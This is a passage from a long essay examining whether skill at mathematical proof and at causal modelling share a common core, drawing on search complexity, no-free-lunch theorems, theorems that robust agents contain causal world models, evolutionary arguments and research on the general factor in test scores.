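The factor 2^ℓ makes the search impractical. For a 12-bit program, the search takes about 4,000 times as long as the program itself, which might be bearable, but for a 100-bit program it takes about 10³⁰ times as long. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, describes a version of his ideal agent that a computer could run, and its computation time contains the same factor.

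Good judgement can greatly shorten a search. Ota and colleagues' system has four options at each step. Trying every fifty-step sequence would take about 40 trillion years, but a guide that discarded two wrong options at each step would cut that to 13 days. Good doctors narrow their search in the same way when they ask about a patient's new medicine and ignore irrelevant details such as the colour of the patient's shoes.

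A system could learn such judgement from its own attempts. It proposes next steps, scores them by how promising they look, tries the best and checks the result. Then it raises the scores of the kinds of step that led to success and lowers the others. The loop is the same whether the steps are lemmas or experiments, although experiments usually give slower feedback.

It is an open question how much of this would be common to proof and causal modelling. If they are like Go and chess, where DeepMind's learning method carried over but its trained networks did not, the shared core is a way of learning, and practice at proofs would teach a system nothing about what causes colds. The core would be much more substantial if some of the judgement carried over, such as a sense of when to give up on an approach or how to split a problem into parts. Neither Levin's method nor Solomonoff's prior settles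 this, because neither involves learned judgement about where to look.

### One method or many

This is close to the disagreement between the compact and ensemble hypotheses. In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, DragonGod requires a general method to be efficient, since random search would eventually solve any finite problem. If general intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at predicting in one domain should also get better in many others, whereas if it is an ensemble, the system mostly has to learn each domain separately.

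DragonGod does not count AIXI as compact, even though its definition fits in a few lines. By "compact" DragonGod means "non-composite", and AIXI's predictions come from a mixture of every possible program, most of them suited to very little. The point applies to Yudkowsky's candidate too. A short principle could describe a system that works through thousands of unrelated parts, and an engineer could then remove the parts that do proofs without changing the rest.

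DragonGod thinks humans look more like an ensemble. People with damage to one region of the visual cortex can lose the ability to recognise faces but still tell other objects apart, and people who practise chess or the piano seem to develop special circuits for those skills. But in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests an underlying flexible way of learning.

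A commenter on the essay objected that there are three possibilities, not two. A mind might use one process for everything, have a fixed set of special processes, or make new special processes as it needs them. DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly meant to describe the third kind of mind, and argued that improving such a mind's general layer would help it learn new domains faster but would not make it more accurate in every domain it already knows. Such a mind could have correlated coverage, but practice at proofs would do little to improve its skill at causal questions.

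### No free lunch

DragonGod's other reason to doubt a compact method is the no-free-lunch theorems. In the version for learning, every method that sorts things into two classes has the same average accuracy on examples it hasn't seen, 50 per cent, averaged over all possible problems. For example, if five objects are each labelled 0 or 1 and a learner has seen that the first four labels are 1, only two of the 32 possible labellings fit what it has seen, and they differ on the fifth label. If all 32 are equally likely, no guess about the fifth is better than a coin toss. Under a related theorem about search, a method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on others.

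The usual reply is that real problems are nothing like a random sample of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, formalize this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all random data are incompressible. At most about one random string in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself. Real datasets compress very well, so an average over all possible problems mostly covers problems that hardly ever come up.

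Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns even in data far from the kind they were designed for. They turned each row of data tables, such as airline delay records, into an image with one pixel per number, and trained small image-recognition networks on the results. These networks rely on neighbouring pixels being related, as they are in photographs but not in images made from tables, yet they still classified new rows well. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simpler sequences than chance would.

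The reply refutes the claim that general learning is impossible. But the experiments tested classification and the continuation of sequences, not proof or intervention, so they support a shared bias only in prediction. Structure also does not guarantee that one method will suffice. The same commenter on DragonGod's essay pictured a flat plain with a hundred sharp spikes. A search for high ground can exploit plenty of structure there, but it has to find each spike separately.

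A general method may also exist but perform worse than specialized ones. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a LessWrong essay from 2014, gives an invented example in which a machine has social, spatial and scientific scores out of 100, and its power is the product of the three. If machines with scores of (10, 10, 10) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build, the specialist has a power of 2,500 and the generalist only 1,000. Whether building real machines involves similar trade-offs in effort is an empirical question, and the no-free-lunch theorems have no bearing on it.

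Compressibility is the wrong thing to measure for mathematics. A short program can list every theorem of a formal system by going through all possible derivations in order of length, so the full set of theorems has very low Kolmogorov complexity. The program is useless to a mathematician because it takes far too long to reach anything interesting, and Kolmogorov complexity does not measure running time. A preference for simple hypotheses can help a scientist guess the rule behind a set of observations, but a mathematician already has the rules and needs a quick way to search their consequences.

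## Does general competence require a causal model?

One can start with an agent that already performs well and work out what it must have learned, rather than propose a core and work out what it covers. Richens and Everitt (2024) took this approach in *Robust agents learn causal world models* and proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

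### A clinic that loses its virus

In a hypothetical clinic, for example, half the patients have a virus. Of these, 90 per cent have inflamed lungs, compared with 30 per cent of the others, so 60 per cent of all patients have inflamed lungs. Drug A cures exactly the patients with inflammation, and drug B cures exactly those without it. An agent that has to choose one drug for the whole clinic without examining anyone chooses A, which cures 60 per cent of patients.

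Then a vaccination campaign eliminates the virus. If the virus was causing inflammation, only 30 per cent of patients now have inflamed lungs, and the agent should switch to B, which cures 70 per cent. If instead inflamed lungs were making people catch the virus, 60 per cent still have inflammation, and A remains the better drug. As in the pill example, the old records fit both accounts equally well, so an agent that reliably picks the right drug after such a change must rely on something beyond those records.

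Regret measures how far an agent falls short. It is the difference between two average scores, one for the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) and one for the agent's own:

regret = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

U is the score, here 1 for a cured patient and 0 for any other. If the virus did cause inflammation and the agent keeps prescribing A after the campaign, it cures 30 per cent of patients when it could have cured 70 per cent, so its regret is 0.4.

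### How choices reveal causes

Suppose that the virus causes inflammation and that the agent always chooses the best drug. An observer who knows what the drugs do can learn what the virus does by describing imaginary populations to the agent and noting which drug it picks.

In one such population, a fraction s of the patients come from the clinic after the campaign. The rest have breathed smoke that inflamed their lungs. When s is 0, everyone has inflammation and the agent picks A. When s is 1, it picks B. It switches where exactly half of the patients have inflammation:

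0.3s + (1 − s) = 0.5, so s = 5/7, or about 0.714

The observer doesn't know the 0.3, but sees the switch at 0.714 and can solve the same equation for the missing number. A similar series of questions about a population in which everyone has the virus gives 0.9. The two rates differ, so the virus affects inflammation. Under the other account, both rates would be 0.6.

The general proof works back through the causes. Once the observer knows how the virus affects inflammation, they can infer from the agent's choices for the ordinary clinic how common the virus is, then what affects the virus, and so on.

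An agent that is slightly worse than optimal may switch drugs too early or too late. If its regret can be as high as 0.02, it may pick either drug whenever their cure rates are within two percentage points of each other. The switch can then come anywhere between 0.70 and 0.73, and the observer's estimate of the 30 per cent can be anywhere from 28.6 to 31.4. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles this range. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. Because of this error, the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model contains enough information to find low-regret policies for any objective that depends on the same variables.

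### What the agent has to survive

The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the agent keeps its regret low after any "local intervention". This is a change that resets a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Such a change might set the variable to a fixed value, shift it by a constant or swap yes for no. The agent must also do the same under every random mixture of these changes, and the changes can affect variables it never observes.

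The result is less surprising than it first sounds, because an agent that always knows what to do after someone removes the virus is already answering questions at Pearl's second level, intervention. It is more surprising that an observer who sees only which drug the agent chooses can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that influence the score. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that performs well under fewer kinds of change would still have some causal knowledge, but their theorem doesn't show how much.

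The right decision must also depend on the environment. If a third drug cured everyone, the agent could always prescribe it and learn nothing about viruses. There are also a few finely balanced exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely another one varies but not the average score. The original proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables that determine the score, which is true of classifying an image but false of most actions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes that restriction.

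A more awkward assumption is that somebody tells the agent what has changed. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that being told makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least as much knowledge. Their argument is sound, but it applies only to agents that succeed. If nobody mentions the vaccination campaign and the agent examines no patients, it will go on prescribing A even with a perfect causal model. Its regret is then high, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

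The theorem implies that training on the clinic's records alone can't guarantee the right choice of drug after the campaign, because the records fit both accounts.

### Many goals in one environment

A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025; first titled *General agents need world models*), keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state in full, and the rules never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate δ up to depth n if it achieves every goal of depth n or less with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

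From the agent's policy alone, one can then estimate the probability p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.03 at depth 401. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) must contain an accurate model if it does so at great enough depth. With p = 0.3, its error is again about 0.03 at depth 4,001.

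The proof again relies on a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose that a drug cures 30 per cent of patients and the agent will give it to 100 of them. The agent succeeds if it presses the left button and at most k patients recover, or if it presses the right button and more than k recover. It must choose a button before treating anyone. An optimal agent presses right when k is small and left when k is large, and switches at k = 30, the median number of recoveries. Dividing that number by 100 gives the cure rate.

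The requirement doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow down the probabilities at all from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. For example, an agent choosing between two drugs for one patient needs to know only which is better, not the actual cure rates.

They also tested agents that break the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the formula gave no guarantee of the extracted model's accuracy. The model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

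The argument comes close to proving correlated coverage within a single domain. It requires the agent to be competent only at a small set of simple either-or goals, yet the resulting model contains enough information to plan for any goal in that environment. However, an agent that plans poorly would still fail, even with a perfect model.

### Predictive or causal?

The extracted model predicts what each of the agent's actions will do, which is a kind of causal knowledge, but it leaves out causal relations between things present at the same moment. Suppose each day's state in the clinic records whether a patient has the virus and whether the lungs are inflamed. An agent could know exactly how each drug changes the next day's record without knowing whether the virus causes inflammation or the reverse. It could pursue any goal with those drugs and still not know what to do when a vaccination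 campaign changes the clinic from outside. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar limit from weaker assumptions. The agent may choose at random and needs only a low average regret, so it can fail badly at some goals. If its actions count as interventions, one can recover their approximate effects, but generally not counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who recovered on drug A would have recovered on drug B.

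*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state, provided that their failure rate is below one half. (At one half, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or choice and reveal nothing.) Oddly, the extension holds even if all states look identical to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it no longer needs to know the underlying world.

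The 2025 theorem requires an agent to be uniformly capable, but *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that general agents in very large environments cannot be good at everything, which makes worst-case guarantees uninformative. The paper instead offers a test for single transitions. An agent that passes has an accurate model of the transitions tested, perhaps the few on which its success depends, but may be badly wrong about the rest. This picture of a capable agent is more believable, but it weakens the inference from broad success to a complete causal model.

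### What it means to contain a model

All of these results recover all or part of a model from behaviour. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* objects that the term "world model" suggests a component the agent consults when it thinks, whereas the 2024 theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a model from the agent's decisions. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues accept this limit for their own result, which does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

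Nayebi comes slightly closer to describing an agent's internals, with a theorem about memory. Suppose two patients look the same today but have different histories, and one will probably recover on a drug while the other probably won't. An agent that bets correctly on both must distinguish them in its memory. But this applies only to distinctions that the tasks test. If the tasks fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must preserve what each group requires. The proof doesn't require one component to serve two groups, so it doesn't support the claim that the groups share machinery.

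### Does any of this reach mathematics?

The clinic example shows that causal competence, in the sense of these theorems, does not imply any ability to prove things. If the virus causes inflammation, the whole causal model is three numbers: how common the virus is, and how common inflammation is with and without it. An agent with those numbers and a rule for comparing two averages has zero regret after every change the theorem considers, but it cannot prove even that A implies A. In Cifuentes's version, the agent likewise needs to understand only "the arithmetic to decide which goal is more likely". Slides on the first theorem from Causal Incentives (2024) label the further step from robustness to general competence as a conjecture.

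A larger environment would demand more calculation, but the theorems measure only the information in a policy, not the work of computing it. This omission matters a great deal for proof. A formal system can be treated as an environment in which the state is the list of formulas written so far, the actions are the permitted steps, and a goal is to write down a certain theorem. (Meeting the 2025 assumptions would require limiting the length of the list and allowing erasing.) An agent that achieved such goals would be an excellent prover. Yet the model extracted from it would contain only the rules of the system, which determine the formula that results from each step, and would leave out the agent's skill at choosing steps. A poor prover may know those rules equally well.

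None of these theorems shows that proof ability requires a causal model, and their method could not show this. A perfect prover gives the same proofs whether the virus causes inflammation or inflammation lets in the virus, so no procedure could recover the truth about the clinic from any number of its proofs. The prover might still find the right causal model very quickly once it had data from a trial, but these theorems cover only what a successful agent has already learned, not how it learns.

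## The argument from natural selection

Whatever the theorems leave open, one kind of mind has in fact acquired both abilities. Human brains learned to prove theorems and to send probes to Mars, and this is the main evidence that people offer for a shared core. Yudkowsky makes the case on Arbital, in *general intelligence*, and he and Soares return to it in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, gives a short version in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). None of them numbers the steps, but the argument comes to this:

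1. Humans do advanced mathematics and causal science, and no other animal does either.
2. Natural selection favoured neither.
3. So abilities that selection favoured for other tasks must extend to both.
4. The best explanation is a shared core.
5. Training shapes artificial minds much as selection shaped ours, so a machine that became very good at one would probably have the core, and be good at the other too.

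Bensinger points out that human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, although they evolved under "literally zero selection pressure" to do either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with the peregrine falcon, which can dive through the air at 240 miles an hour, and the sperm whale, which can dive miles below the sea. Neither specialist can do what the other does. Humans outdo both in machines they designed themselves, even though their distant ancestors rarely had an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

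The argument compares species, so it does not depend on one person doing both of the things in step 1, which few people do. Yudkowsky writes that someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not why some pigeons fly faster than others. Mathematicians and rocket engineers also differ largely in what they have studied, whereas bees and beavers start life with different instincts.

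### What did selection favour?

Natural selection can have done very little to directly improve our ability to prove theorems. Deductive proofs go back only about 2,500 years, while our species is some 300,000 years old, and proving theorems has hardly ever led anyone to have more children.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought the human capacity for mathematics was a serious problem for the theory. In an 1870 essay, *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, he argued that early humans would have had no use for some faculties, including the capacity for the abstract ideas of number and form behind arithmetic and geometry. Wallace wrote that selection could have given people in simple societies only "a brain a little superior to that of an ape", yet their brains were nearly as good as a philosopher's. He later added that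 mathematical talent varies too much from person to person to be a product of selection, which tends to make useful traits fairly uniform. He concluded that a spiritual world had intervened.

Wallace treated mathematical ability as a separate faculty that needed its own explanation. The modern argument keeps his observation but drops that assumption. If mathematics is a by-product of abilities that did help people survive, selection never had to favour it. Large differences between people are also less puzzling, since they depend on schooling and interest as well as on the underlying abilities.

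Causal reasoning, by contrast, is useful for survival. A hunter following a wounded antelope works out from its tracks how long ago it passed and where it is probably heading. A toolmaker has to foresee how a stone will break, and anyone who lives in a group needs some idea of what will make a rival angry. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that intelligence is an advantage because it lets us "model, predict, and manipulate reality", which is close to a definition of causal modelling.

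In *General Intelligence*, the psychologist Kenneth Koenigshofer (2017) gives a theoretical reason to think that selection favoured general intelligence. Selection can adapt a species only to conditions that recur over many generations, so it can't adapt one to novelty itself. But novel problems have an abstract structure that does recur. An unfamiliar predator and an unfamiliar fruit have little in common, but in both cases causes have effects, some features go together and similar things tend to behave alike. Selection could produce an innate grasp of these relations, which would help with problems nobody had met before.

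So step 2 is true of rocket science but probably false of the everyday causal reasoning that rocket science extends, which leaves mathematics as the only real surprise. This correction strengthens the argument less than it first appears to. A species selected for causal reasoning did turn out to be capable of proof as well, but our ancestors were also selected for language, imitation and dealing with one another, and any of these may have contributed more to proof than causal reasoning did. Language and social skills are plausible contributors because a proof is a series of sentences meant to convince a critic.

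A sense of number is much older than proof. Bensinger makes an exception for traits such as the ability to tell four objects from five. Many animals can tell larger amounts from smaller ones, and they do better when the ratio is large. This ability may well help a child learn arithmetic, but comparing amounts cannot show that there are infinitely many primes.

### Modules and general mechanisms

Natural selection may not produce abilities general enough to extend to mathematics and science. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, see the mind as mostly a collection of modules, specialised mechanisms that each solve one recurrent problem, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. In a passage quoted in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003), they write that general mechanisms are weak because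 "jacks of all trades are masters of none". An animal with only general methods would have countless possible actions at every moment and no way to tell which were worth considering. Proofs are hard to find for the same reason. Cosmides and Tooby accept that humans can improvise, but they call this ability an enigma.

Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a logic puzzle. People see four cards and a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and must say which cards to turn over to find out whether any card breaks the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter get it right. When the rule is one that people might cheat on, such as that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, about three quarters get it right, although the logic is the same. Cosmides inferred that people have a module for detecting cheats. If she is right, people can be good at one kind of deduction without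 being good at deduction in general. Other psychologists explain the result by ordinary experience with rules about permission, which would make spotting violations of them a learned skill.

Chiappe and MacDonald reply that evolved motives direct general methods towards useful goals. Hunger gives a child a problem to solve and a sign of success, but leaves the solution open. The child can cry for a parent, repeat what worked yesterday or make an elaborate plan. They add that the climate of the past million years changed unpredictably, turning forest into cold steppe and back, sometimes within decades, which would have favoured flexible animals over those with fixed solutions. Koenigshofer objects that their account implicitly relies on recurrence, since they define an adaptation as something that helped "with sufficient frequency". His own theory keeps much of their conclusion and gives selection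 something stable to act on.

It is also hard to tell an evolved module from a practised skill. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) note in *The evolution of general intelligence* that solving equations or choosing a chess move can become fast and automatic with practice, and then looks much like an instinct. Even if an adult has separate mechanisms for algebra and mechanics, both may have developed from one general capacity to learn.

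A general capacity does not have to be simple either. In 2002 Yudkowsky described intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts, which he compared to organs. This picture is rather different from the short Bayesian principle he proposes on Arbital. The heart supplies oxygen that everything the body does depends on, not just running down prey. A memory system that holds intermediate results could likewise serve both proofs and experiments, and it would then be both a module and part of a shared core.

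Nobody seriously proposes an evolved module for proof, so step 3 must be true in some form. The weak point is the move to step 4, because different abilities may have been extended to different tasks. Proof may draw mostly on language and number, and rocket science on tool use and a sense of space.

### Humans and other animals

Yudkowsky relies here on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated perhaps six or seven million years ago. That left little time for evolution to improve separate mechanisms for mathematics, engineering, law and music, which strengthens his case for deep commonalities between tasks.

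This is a good argument that human abilities in general have something in common. It is weaker for any particular pair of abilities, because it rests on a single comparison between two species that differ in many ways. Humans also sweat more and throw better than chimpanzees, but that doesn't suggest that sweating and algebra share a common core.

Comparing many species provides more evidence. One analysis that Burkart and colleagues review combined results for 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of laboratory task, such as reaching food by a detour. A single dimension of ability correctly predicted 85 per cent of the species rankings. The great apes ranked highest, and groups with larger brains generally did better. In another study, one factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and getting at hidden food across 62 primate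 species.

Yet gains in one area do not always bring gains in others. Hyenas match the larger monkeys and apes at social reasoning but show no sign of being especially clever at anything else. Marmosets and tamarins do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social tasks and worse on physical ones.

Several commentators on the article doubted that a common factor reveals a general ability. Arden and Zietsch expect positive correlations even in an animal whose mind is made up entirely of separate modules, because a harmful mutation that affects several modules will usually damage all of them. Between species, a larger brain or better-insulated nerves could improve many separate mechanisms together. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that such a statistical abstraction warrants no conclusions about how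 cognition works or evolved. In *Domains of generality*, Buskell (2017) objects that the article uses "general intelligence" in several non-equivalent senses.

The best evidence against these critics comes from studies of mice. Burkart and colleagues report that one factor typically accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in mice's scores on a set of learning tasks. Mice that scored high on this factor were also better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. When researchers trained the animals' working memory, their general scores rose, mainly because they became better at ignoring distractions. A purely statistical abstraction would not respond to training in this way. Attention and working memory are therefore plausible parts of a shared core, but they can't be all of it, since mice have both and can't do mathematical proofs.

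A study of small children is harder to reconcile with the argument. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on physical tasks, which tested their understanding of space, quantities and causality. They did better than both kinds of ape on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone. If humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in having a better all-purpose reasoner, the children should have had some advantage on the physical tasks too. However, their brains were still far from mature, and many of the apes were much older, so the advantage may develop later. It may also depend on what children later learn from other people.

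Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli think that causal reasoning itself sets humans apart. One standard test uses a clear tube with food inside and a hole that traps the food if the animal moves it the wrong way. Rooks learn to avoid the trap much faster than chimpanzees do, but Penn (2011) reports that their success doesn't transfer to other versions of the problem. He concludes that animals learn visible relations, such as the need to push food away from a hole, and that only humans reason about unseen mechanisms such as gravity and rigidity, which apply to many tasks. He thinks other animals lack the ability to reason by analogy.

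Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, extend this to the mind as a whole and argue that humans differ from other animals in kind, because only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. Such reasoning is one of the more promising candidates for a shared core. A mathematician who notices that two problems have the same structure seems to be doing much the same thing as an engineer who notices that a blocked pipe behaves like a faulty circuit.

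Not everyone accepts that the gap is so sharp. Chiappe and MacDonald describe experiments in which the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To get it, a raven had to repeatedly pull up some string with its beak and hold the loop down with a foot. Some ravens did this soon after first seeing the problem, without a long period of trial and error. But each pull brings the meat visibly closer, so the birds may have needed less foresight than it seems. In an earlier review, *Causal cognition in human and nonhuman animals* (2007), Penn and Povinelli found that the evidence fits neither the traditional view that animals merely form associations nor the one that they draw causal inferences as people do.

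### From selection to training

Step 5 applies the argument to machines. The best-known objection comes from AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on how suddenly AI would improve, *Takeoff speeds*, which Richard Ngo quotes and examines in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argued that chimpanzees were not selected for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes made them much better at all three. Because AI developers select directly for usefulness, he expected AI to improve more steadily.

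His point also weakens the case for a shared core. If chimpanzees were never selected for mathematics or science, their failure at both is weak evidence of how closely the two are connected. After thousands of generations of breeding for causal reasoning alone, an ape might become a good mechanic and still be unable to prove anything. No such animal exists, and human evolution did not select for causal reasoning alone either, so we cannot learn from either species what happens when training improves only one of the two abilities.

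Ngo doubts that developers will do so much better than evolution. Developers leave most of a network's design to an automatic procedure they don't understand well, and they may train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the skills generalise. He gave only a 30 per cent chance that they would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. A commenter on his essay thought that simple changes to chimpanzees had very likely existed, since humans did evolve, and that the real question was whether developers would overlook the equivalent for AI.

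If Ngo is right, AI may sometimes acquire broad abilities by accident, as humans did. Natural selection did not reward proof, so human proof had to come from abilities that were useful for something else. But developers can reward proof directly, using a checker to score every attempt, and a machine might become good at it by a much narrower route. Bensinger accepts that narrow systems could in principle match humans in a hard science, but he strongly expects developers to find general reasoners first. The human example can't settle this, since humans didn't acquire proof by the narrow route. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2002 that humans are not good examples of minds in general.

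### If culture did much of the work

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to knowledge that builds up over generations. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved to death in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate a local fern, nardoo, without preparing it in the way that makes it safe. They were no less intelligent than the people around them but had not grown up there.

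Another of Henrich's examples bears directly on causal modelling. Bitter manioc contains compounds that release cyanide, and people in the Amazon remove them by scraping, washing and boiling the root over several days. A cook who skipped some of the steps might notice nothing wrong for years, because the poison builds up slowly. Probably no one reasoned out the whole procedure. Cooks can follow it perfectly without knowing why it works, so some of what looks like skill at causal modelling is an inherited recipe.

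Small improvements in copying can have large effects on how much a culture keeps. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the first failure comes on average at attempt number

1 / (1 − p)

This is 10 when p is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 95 per cent and 100 when it is 99 per cent. Ngo uses the step from 90 to 95 per cent to show how a modest change in ability could make culture far more useful. A species that became slightly better at copying would keep more of its discoveries about knots, medicines, metals and numbers alike. This would explain why humans surpass chimpanzees at so many things at once, even if no core links proof to causal modelling in particular. In the same way, a good library improves its readers' mathematics and engineering even though its mathematics books don't teach them engineering.

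Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a learner has to be able to absorb it. People have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none has learned algebra. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend judging a mind's generality by how much it can learn, not how much it knows. By that standard, a child who can learn both geometry and metalwork from teachers is already very general. Penn and colleagues likewise argue that language or culture alone can't fully explain the gap between humans and other animals.

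Burkart and colleagues think that culture and general ability evolved together. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, but an animal gains more useful skills from a large brain if it can learn from others. Learning from others also involves much individual practice, so selection for either kind of learning tends to improve the other. Among primates, the species that learn most from one another also innovate most. In their commentary, Arslan and colleagues reply that a proper test should also include species that are less social, perhaps even octopuses, to see whether their abilities are less closely correlated.

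Even if culture accounts for much of these abilities, the argument from selection still shows that a brain with no special preparation for proof can learn both proof and causal science, given teachers and many generations of accumulated work. This satisfies Yudkowsky's weak sense of coverage, the capacity to reach an answer eventually with a great deal of help. It gives much less reason to expect that skill at one will bring skill at the other. As far as anyone knows, people tracked animals, mixed poisons and built boats for nearly all of our history without proving a theorem. If proof and causal reasoning share a core, using it on causes for hundreds of thousands of years was not enough to produce mathematics.

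Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities took off when culture allowed each generation to keep what the last one had learned, and that AI training has no similar barrier left to overcome. Language models learn from written human culture from the start, including both Euclid's proofs and repair manuals. A model that is good at both proof and causal questions may have a shared core, or it may have learned each skill from different texts.

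## What correlated scores show

A shared core should show up in test scores, because anyone with more of it would do better on many tests at once. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Their marks in French and English, for example, had a correlation of 0.67. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of marks that the other predicts, which here is about 45 per cent. (The figure of 67 per cent in *general intelligence* is the correlation itself.)

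Later researchers found the same pattern in tests of vocabulary, memory, spatial skill and many other abilities. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single general ability, g, which contributes to every test alongside skills specific to that test. If g is the only thing two tests have in common, their correlation is the product of their correlations with g. Two tests that each correlate with g at 0.8 would then correlate with each other at 0.64.

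To extract a general factor, a statistician puts all the tests on one scale, gives each a weight and adds up everyone's weighted scores. The best weights are those that make the totals differ as much as possible from person to person. (A limit on the size of the weights stops them from simply growing.) This total is the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, its share of all the variation is

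(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, their first principal component accounts for 55 per cent of the total variance. It would account for 10 per cent even if the tests were unrelated, so the percentage means little without the number of tests. Factor analysis, a closely related method, leaves out the variation specific to each test and would give 50 per cent for the correlated tests and zero for the unrelated ones.

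Real people come close to this example. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that human test scores correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and that the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation. The factor is also very stable across different sets of tests. Krakauer cites a study in which general factors from separately designed sets correlated above 0.95.

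### A general factor without a core

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can appear in a mind with no general ability at all. Suppose a mind has 100 independent elements, each stronger in some people than in others. Each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random, and the score is the sum of their strengths. Any two tests will have about 25 elements in common, so their correlation is about

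25 / 50 = 0.5

Ten such tests would produce a general factor about as strong as the human one. Yet the ten tests would probably have no element in common, because the chance that all ten use any given element is 1 in 1,024. Thomson's model can also reproduce the stability of the factor. If two researchers each created 20 such tests, the total scores on the two sets would correlate at about 0.95, because each total would draw on nearly every element.

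Thomson's model rules out a single core, but proof and causal modelling could still share many elements. If each used 50 elements, removing all those used for proof would also remove about half of those used for causal modelling. So even someone who rejects g might expect the two abilities to be hard to separate.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and then help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, and the mathematics later helps with physics. This is a form of transfer, and by adulthood it produces a positive manifold.

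Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Spearman's view. Each test requires many separate processes, but nearly all tests require attention and the ability to hold information in mind. Someone who is weak at these does badly whatever their other strengths. If this is why proof and causal reasoning correlate in people, the correlation might not carry over to machines. A computer that can store a thousand intermediate steps doesn't have this limit, so its abilities in proof and causal reasoning could differ much more than a person's.

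Ordinary circumstances can also make scores correlate without a shared core. Scott Alexander lists several in Astral Codex Ten, including better schooling, better childhood nutrition, less exposure to lead and better test-taking skills.

### Differences between people and between species

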